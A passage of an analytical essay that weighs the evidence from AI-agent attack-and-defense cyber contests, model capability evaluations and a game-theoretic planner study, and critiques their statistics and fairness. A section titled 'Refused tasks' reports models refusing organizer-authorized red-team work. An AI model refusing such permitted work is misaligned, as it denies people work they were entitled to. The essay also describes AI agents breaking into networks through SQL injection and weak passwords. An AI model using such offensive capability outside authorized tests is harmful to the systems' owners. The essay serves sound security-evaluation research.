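With more time, attackers would probably have captured more flags. They might not have gained more footholds, because defenders would also have had longer to fix the remaining flaws.

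### Human help and faulty tools

When attacking or defending agents got stuck, people gave them guidance, which the agents did not always follow. The researchers do not report how often people intervened or which side they helped more. The success rates may therefore overstate how well agents perform alone, and the comparison between attack and defense could be biased toward either side.

Problems with netcat, the remote-shell tool, affected only attackers, but they probably lowered the 28% initial-access rate less than it first appears. An attacker normally opens a remote shell by running a command on the target, and the researchers already counted running code as initial access. The lost time more likely reduced the number of flags attackers captured.

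The two teams may not have had equal conditions either. They used the same model and instructions, yet Team 2 won 9 of the 11 decisive matches. Equal teams would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time. Team 1's attackers gained access in 8 matches and Team 2's in 5, while Team 2 averaged 170 availability points to Team 1's 149. The researchers always started the agents in the same order, which they acknowledge could have affected the results.

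### Equipment, numbers and budgets at CCDC

Anthropic could not reproduce all of the students' equipment for Claude at the 2025 western regional final, so Claude didn't have to defend physical devices such as vulnerable security cameras. A year later, according to qweary, the AI team again had no camera, and also lacked the thermal printer and the control panel for the simulated power plant.

The AI team had fewer devices for the red team to attack. Attackers repeatedly set off the lights and sirens on the students' control panels, and students who unplugged their panels lost points. The AI team had no panel, so it avoided these attacks, but how much it gained depends on how the organizers scored missing equipment. If they gave it no points for the panel, it may have lost more than a student team whose panel worked for part of the day.

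The AI team was also much larger, with 30 to 40 agents, while qweary puts the student teams at roughly six members each. The additional agents did not necessarily let it do proportionally more work. In Swarnam, for example, the specialized agents could not use the hacking tools themselves. The coordinating agent had to run each command and pass back the result, so work that eight agents could have done at the same time went through one. Anthropic has not said whether its defending agents had a similar bottleneck.

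Each student team had $100 of Claude use, while the AI team, by qweary's account, had no limit. In the 23 matches, each team's use cost about $4.50 per quarter of an hour. At that rate, $100 would keep two agents running for five or six hours of a two-day contest. This estimate is rough because models and prices had changed by 2026, but the students could not have kept dozens of agents running throughout.

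### How hard the red team attacked

Claude's tenth place in the February 2025 qualifier probably overstates how well it defended, because the red team attacked the human teams more aggressively. Anthropic does not report how many attacks each team faced, so readers cannot estimate where Claude would have finished under equally aggressive attacks.

At the 2026 regional, the red team's lead raised and lowered the pressure on particular teams during play, and qweary could use Swarnam to adjust almost at once. A team's rank therefore depended partly on the lead's decisions. The AI team may have received more attention than most. qweary had designed Swarnam knowing it would face an AI team and had studied such teams' weaknesses. About 30 people attacked over the two days, three times as many as qweary had expected.

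In the national final, by contrast, each team faced its own group of two to four attackers, and attacks on other groups' targets were rare, according to qweary. Suppose two equally good teams each earn 3,000 points before penalties and lose 300 for each attacker they face. The team facing two attackers would finish with 2,400 points and the team facing four with 1,800. The attackers' skill matters as much as their number. The student team one place above Claude faced qweary and three colleagues, while Claude faced a different group, so their ranking is weak evidence of which team defended better.

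The malware was a fairer test because the red team planted it on all eleven networks. Only one student team withstood it, and the AI team apparently did not.

### Refused tasks

Some models refused red-team tasks at the 2026 events, although the organizers had authorized the attacks. qweary reports that several red-team members met such refusals at the national final, especially when working on the control systems of a simulated water treatment plant. At the regional, one of qweary's sessions started refusing all attack tasks.

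Developers train models to decline requests that could help criminals, and a request to attack a practice network can look just like a request to attack a real one. Models are less likely to decline a request to repair a web page or remove an intruder, so refusals lower the measured performance of attacking agents more than that of defending agents. Refusals also make these contests a poor guide to what attackers could do with a less restricted model. Nobody has published a count of the refusals or of the points lost because of them.

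### A planner that changed the results

Changing the harness can also alter the balance between attack and defense, even with the same model. A 2026 paper, also titled *Cybersecurity AI*, reports that agents with a game-theoretic planner beat agents without one by roughly 2 to 1 in attack-defense matches. Most of its authors work for Alias Robotics, which built the planner, the harness and the model used in the matches.

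The planner first has a language model read the agent's log and draw an attack graph, which maps the steps that could lead from the starting point to a flaw. It scores each step by how much work the agent needed to reach the flaw, measured in messages, text and cost. In a log of 101 messages, for example, a flaw 11 messages away scores 0.9 out of 1 on the message measure, and a flaw one message away scores 1.

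The planner then treats the graph as a game in which an attacker chooses a route and a defender chooses where to look. It divides the defender's checks so as to make the attacker's best chance of success as small as possible:

minimize over *d* the maximum over *r* of [1 − *C*(*d*, *r*)]

Here *d* is the division of checks, *r* is the attacker's route and starting point, and *C* is the chance of catching the attacker. In the paper's example, one route goes through a database and another through a file upload. The defender puts 33% of its checks on the database and 67% on a later point along the upload route. The attacker uses the database route 67% of the time and succeeds in 3.5% of cases. Neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium.

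Finally, a language model turns the result into short written advice and adds it to the agent's standing instructions. The planner repeats the process about every 80 tool calls.

The researchers tested the planner on two machines, cowsay and pingpong, that they rated "very easy". Every team had an attacker and a defender running on the same model, alias1. The table shows how teams with the planner did against teams without it. The remaining matches were ties.

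| Agents that used the planner | Cowsay: won / lost | Pingpong: won / lost | Both machines: won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33.3% / 42.9% | 19.0% / 23.8% | 11–14 |
| Defender only | 57.1% / 28.6% | 25.0% / 15.0% | 17–9 |
| Both, with separate graphs | 52.9% / 23.5% | 13.6% / 31.8% | 12–11 |
| Both, with a shared graph | 38.1% / 33.3% | 52.4% / 28.6% | 19–13 |

The paper reports 25 matches for each pairing on each machine, but its percentages fit 17 to 22 matches instead, so the last column uses those counts.

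The 2-to-1 claim comes from the shared graph on pingpong, where the percentages imply 11 wins, 6 losses and 4 ties. Evenly matched teams would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. On cowsay the same arrangement barely won, and over both machines its lead was about 1.5 to 1. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 2-to-1 figure without mentioning the closer result on cowsay.

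Teams with a shared graph won about 20 matches and lost 6 against teams whose agents had separate graphs, a result that chance alone would rarely produce. But agents on the shared-graph teams also shared their context, so each could use what the other had learned. The researchers did not test teams that shared context without the planner, so sharing context might account for much of the gain. It would have helped the attacker on Opera, whose teammate could read the site's code.

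The planner seems to have helped defenders more than attackers. Teams that gave it only to their defender won more often than they lost, while teams that gave it only to their attacker lost slightly more often than they won. The researchers suspect that guided attackers kept trying routes that no longer worked. In a separate test against a target with no live defender, attackers succeeded in 6 of 14 attempts with the planner and 2 of 15 without it. These samples are also small, but they suggest that a harness that helps an agent attack a fixed target may not help it against an opponent that reacts.

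### The age of the models

The 23 matches used a version of Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025. Models have since become much better at attacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

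A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about fivefold between May 2025 and April 2026. Both models exceeded that trend. The estimate is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

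These results do not translate directly into a higher break-in rate for the 23 matches. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The test is therefore better evidence of what an agent can do after gaining a foothold than of how often it gains one. It casts most doubt on the single root flag in 46 entries. Other AISI results are more relevant to the 28% figure, because Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level puzzles that require finding and exploiting flaws. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025.

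The model could also use far more tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Each attempt could use up to 100 million, while all 23 matches together used fewer than 14 million by the researchers' count. AISI found that performance was still improving at the 100-million limit, so the larger budget explains some of the difference between the old and new results.

A newer model would also defend better, and AISI has no comparable series for patching. Suppose a new attacker could exploit 60% of machines if nobody patched them. If a new defender patched half of those in time, the attacker would get into 30% of machines, close to the 28% in 2025. If the defender patched only one in six in time, the attacker would get into 50%. The 28% figure is out of date as a measure of what agents can do, but the new results cannot show whether the gap between attack and defense has widened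 or narrowed.

### Which side each condition favored

| Condition | Event | Side favored | Is the size of the effect known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders had administrator access, attackers only an address | 23 matches | Defense | No |
| 15-minute limit | 23 matches | Defense, mainly by cutting off attacks after the first foothold | No |
| Ban on denial of service | 23 matches | Defense | No, but at most 200 points per team in each match |
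| Ban on changing passwords | 23 matches | Attack | No |
| People redirected stuck agents | 23 matches | Unclear, since both sides had help | No |
| Trouble with remote shells | 23 matches | Defense | No |
| Model from May 2025 | 23 matches | Unclear, since attack and defense may both have improved | Only for attack, in tests without defenders |
| AI team had no physical devices to defend | Western regional finals, 2025 and 2026 | Probably the AI team | No |
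| Red team attacked Claude less hard | Western regional qualifier, February 2025 | AI team | No |
| 30 to 40 agents against about six students with $100 of Claude use | Western regional final, 2026 | AI team | No |
| Separate attackers for each team | National final, 2026 | Unclear | No |
| Models refused some red-team tasks | Western regional and national finals, 2026 | Defense | No |
| Game-theoretic planner | Matches on two very easy machines | Defense, when only one agent used it | Roughly: 17–9 for defenders, 11–14 for attackers |

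## What so few contests can show

Fairer conditions would have made the results easier to interpret, but 23 matches and four CCDC entries would still have been very little evidence. In a sample this small, luck can determine which side appears ahead.

### Why 46 entries are not 46 independent results

*Cybersecurity AI* calculates its main p-value, 0.019, as if its 46 team entries were independent. They provide less evidence than 46 independent entries would, because the two teams in each match had identical machines and ran the same model with the same instructions. Both teams were therefore likely to patch an obvious flaw and to miss a well-hidden one.

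In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams patched something or neither did. If the two teams' results were unrelated, this would happen in about 12. Either both teams gained initial access or neither did in 18 matches, compared with an expected 14.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if two results from the same machine are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they always agree. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for reporting how stable an agent's results are over repeated trials. In the 23 matches, the correlation is about 0.39 for patching and 0.46 for initial access. Dividing 46 by 1.39 gives 33, so the 46 entries provide about as much information about the patching rate as 33 independent ones would.

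Repeated machines further limit what the contests can show. Circus, Opera and Illogical each came up twice, and all 12 defenders on them patched something. Those 12 successes may reflect little more than how easy the three machines were to patch.

### The comparison recalculated

The table repeats the comparison between patching and initial access, using the same match results but different units.

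| Unit | More patching | More breaking in | Equal | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result separate (the researchers' test) | | | | 0.019 |
| Team | 17 | 5 | 24 | 0.017 |
| Match | 10 | 4 | 9 | 0.049 |
| Machine, with repeated matches added together | 7 | 4 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Machine, with repeated matches averaged | 7 | 4 | 8 | 0.23 |

The fourth row is calculated from all matches, in which 25 defenders patched something and 13 attackers got in, a lead of 12 for patching. The two counts differed on 11 of the 19 machines. If agents were equally likely to succeed at either task, each of those 11 leads could just as easily have gone the other way. That makes 2,048 possible combinations, and in 276 of them (13%) one side leads by at least 12 overall. The last row gives every machine equal weight, however often it came up.

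Whether to count matches or machines depends on the question. Counting matches is reasonable for predicting what would happen if the same agents played again on the same 19 machines. But a conclusion about agents on machines in general is better based on a count of machines, because the researchers used only 19. Most readers want the general conclusion, and the evidence for it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

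The defenders' lead may still be real. A test based on 11 machines would miss many real differences, and the best estimate of the lead is still 26 percentage points. But that estimate is less certain than the researchers report. Their 95% confidence interval is 6.7 to 45.5 points, and allowing for shared machines widens it to about −2 to +54.

The result is also fragile. If 23 defenders had patched something instead of 25, the researchers' own method would have given a p-value just above 0.05. Nobody independently checked the patches, so two bad ones would have been easy to miss.

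Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that their results come in pairs but say they deliberately treated them as independent. They call this "a more conservative approach" because it makes a significant difference harder to find. That is true of one kind of pairing, between each team's attack and defense results. Comparing those two results with each other removes some of the luck they share, but this only lowers the p-value from 0.019 to 0.017, because teams that patched were barely more likely than others to break in.

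The other kind of pairing, between two teams on the same machine, has a larger effect in the opposite direction. Ignoring it makes a significant difference easier to find, so the test was not conservative overall. The researchers did settle their analysis plan before collecting any data, so they did not choose the test for the result it gave.

### No significant difference does not mean equal skill

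When Balassone and colleagues counted only defenses that kept every service up, the gap between attack and defense was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that agents "face equivalent challenges in both attack and defense". This goes too far, because a study this small could miss a real difference.

Attackers gained initial access 4.3 percentage points more often than defenders achieved an operational defense. The 95% interval runs from −13.6 to +22.3 points, so the results are compatible with a clear lead for defenders, a larger one for attackers, or no lead. Allowing for shared machines widens the interval to about −22 to +31 points.

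With 46 entries per role, a study has a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of roughly 26 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. If the true gap were 4.3 points, the researchers would have needed about 1,600 entries per role, or 800 matches, to have the same chance of detecting it. At the fees they paid for the model, those matches would have cost less than $7,000, but the platform closed after 23.

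Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the required sample. On a well-known programming benchmark, it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement, according to an analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

To show that two rates are equal, researchers must decide beforehand how large a gap they would ignore. If they chose 10 percentage points and the true rates were identical, they would need about 330 independent entries per role to rule out a larger gap. The 23 matches are too few to show that attackers and defenders succeeded at equal rates, but they are evidence against an overwhelming advantage for attackers under these conditions.

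### What one placing is worth

The CCDC results have the same weakness, more severely. Claude placed fifth out of nine, and all eight comparisons with the student teams depend on its single performance. If its router fails, it can fall behind several teams at once.

One incident more or less can move a team in the middle of the table by two places. Suppose eight student teams score 700, 650, 600 and so on down to 350, and a team of agents scores 475, finishing sixth. If the agents lost 120 points to a router failure, they would have finished fourth without it. They would have finished eighth if a second failure had lost them another 120 points.

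Claude came sixth of nine in the 2025 western final and fifth of nine a year later. This gain is not evidence of a trend, because a team placed at random would finish higher than sixth five times out of nine. The model, harness, network, opponents and attackers had also all changed, so even a jump to first place would not have shown which change was responsible.

Placings can also hide progress. By 2026, the student teams were making some use of Claude too, so a much better team of agents could have finished in the same position because its opponents had also improved.

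Larger contests don't necessarily solve this problem, because a contest can produce thousands of solves and still give only one observation per year. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* describes Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, in which teams work through a fixed set of challenges. The median solve came 26 hours into the contest in 2024 and 13.8 hours into it in 2026. But the size and mix of the challenge set had changed, along with the entrants, their preparation and their tools, and the data can't separate the effects of these changes.

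### How much identical runs vary

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can approach the same task differently each time. Few researchers have measured how much this affects attacks. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, cites a survey that found studies typically ran each model 1 to 10 times. Erdem ran four models 100 times each against one undefended server. The server had a web shop open to SQL injection, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in.

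In this experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 of its 100 runs, and qwen2.5-coder, a small open model, did so in 25. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites this range of success rates, 25% to 85%, as evidence that a single run is an unreliable guide. But the range is across models and doesn't show how much one agent's success rate varies.

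The results for each model are more useful for judging luck. GPT-4o-mini broke into all three services in 56 runs and fell short in 44, so a single run was almost equally likely to succeed or fail. Claude Sonnet 4, in the same version that played the 23 matches, succeeded in all 61 runs that it finished. Anthropic's overloaded servers cut the other 39 short.

The overload also grew worse overnight. Claude's SQL injection succeeded in 84% of the first 50 runs but 54% of the last 50. A smaller study could have produced either figure, depending on when it started. Request limits also slowed the agents in the 23 matches, so some of the differences between those matches may not have been due to skill.

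Erdem's runs also cast doubt on the finding in *Cybersecurity AI* that attackers always failed on machines with an SQL injection flaw. That finding was based on four entries, while the same model succeeded with SQL injection in 69 of Erdem's 100 runs. Erdem's task was much easier, because the model was told to use a tool that automates such attacks and nobody was defending the server. Still, four failures are not strong evidence, since the 95% interval for the success rate reaches 49%.

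On harder tasks, the agents themselves vary more from run to run. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested the same agent twice on 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent reproduced 56 of them in the first run and 52 in the second. The totals are close, but the agent reproduced 11 flaws only in the first run and 7 only in the second, so 18 results changed. Fifteen of the 19 machines in the match study appeared only once, so their results could be just as changeable.

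Averaging over many tasks removes much of this luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks and found that an agent's overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks. Since the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, the same variation would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points over 46 entries. A CCDC placing comes from a single performance, so it involves no averaging.

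### Who decides which results appear

Most of the known results come from people reporting on their own agents. They know their systems best, and they have published unflattering results as well as good ones. But they were not required to publish bad results, and teams whose agents failed at other contests may not have published theirs.

Suppose ten developers each enter an average agent in a different nine-team contest, and only those whose agents finish in the top three write about it. Each agent has a one in three chance of doing so, so about three reports would appear, all describing an agent near the top. Even if every report were accurate, together they would make the agents look better than they are.

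A single developer can create the same bias by running an agent several times and reporting only the best run, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against. At GPT-4o-mini's success rate of 56%, at least one of three runs would succeed 91% of the time.

There is no sign that Balassone and colleagues left out unfavorable matches. Their table includes many draws and failures, and they reported stricter tests that weakened their main result. The match numbers run from 18865 to 18889 with two missing, which could be other players' matches or ones that never started. A list of every match the researchers began would show whether any were left out.

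An agent's score can depend as much on the choice of test as on the choice of run. In a survey, He and colleagues report that an agent called PentestAgent succeeded on 74.2% of its developers' own targets but only 21% of those in AutoPenBench, a benchmark that other researchers also use. The second figure needs checking, because the survey also gives 21% as the score of AutoPenBench's own agent and may have confused the two. If the figure is right, PentestAgent's success rate was more than three times as high on the test its developers designed.

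Teams also choose whether to use agents. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent, but Help Net Security explains that the best teams had already made AI part of their work. Comparing teams with and without agents would therefore partly compare strong teams with weaker ones.

### What a decisive study would need

Researchers would need many more machines to properly compare patching with breaking in, because repeated matches on the same machine are less informative than matches on new ones. If results on the same machine were as similar as the patching results in the 23 matches, 200 entries spread over 100 machines would give about as much information as 144 independent entries, while 200 entries on 20 machines would give only as much as about 44. Reliably detecting a 10-point gap would take around 250 matches, each on a different machine. Building the machines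 and reading the logs would probably cost far more than the model fees, which would be about $2,100 at 2025 rates.

The machines should also be new. He and colleagues describe a comparison between an old set of puzzles and live contests, in which success fell by more than a quarter once the researchers removed cases where the agent had apparently memorized the answer. A complete list of each machine's flaws would let researchers check whether a patch closed a real hole and whether a failed attacker had missed one. Some machines should still be used several times, so that researchers can separate luck from the machine's difficulty.

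Attack and defense also need comparable measures of success. Researchers could compare a foothold with a patch that blocks one, and a captured flag with a patch that stops the attack while keeping the service up. They could also give attackers the machine's source code in half of the matches, which would show how much of the defenders' lead comes from seeing the code.

People should either stay out of the matches or record every hint, its time and the agent that received it. Help can change the result substantially. AutoPenBench's agent succeeded on 21% of tasks alone and 64% with human help.

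The study should record when each attacker first gets in and when each defender first installs a working patch. If attackers typically needed 6 minutes and defenders 8, most patches would arrive too late, even if defenders eventually patched more machines than attackers entered. If the times were reversed, the same number of patches could stop most attacks. An attacker that has not succeeded after 15 minutes might do so in the 16th, so the analysis should treat that attempt as unfinished. Medical researchers use such methods for patients still alive when a trial ends, and Balassone and colleagues recommend a similar analysis for future contests.

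Researchers should publish their logs and have at least two people classify them independently. In an early draft, Erdem counted 91 server errors as cases where Claude refused to attack. Erdem corrected the mistake after a full reading of the logs and has released all 400 for others to check.

Organizers of a live defense contest could let several identical teams of agents enter the same event, though they can't provide 250 machines. Differences between the teams' scores would show how much luck affects a placing when the network and the opponents are the same. Anthropic reportedly had two teams in the 2026 western qualifier, so it may already have a first measurement, but it has not published their scores.
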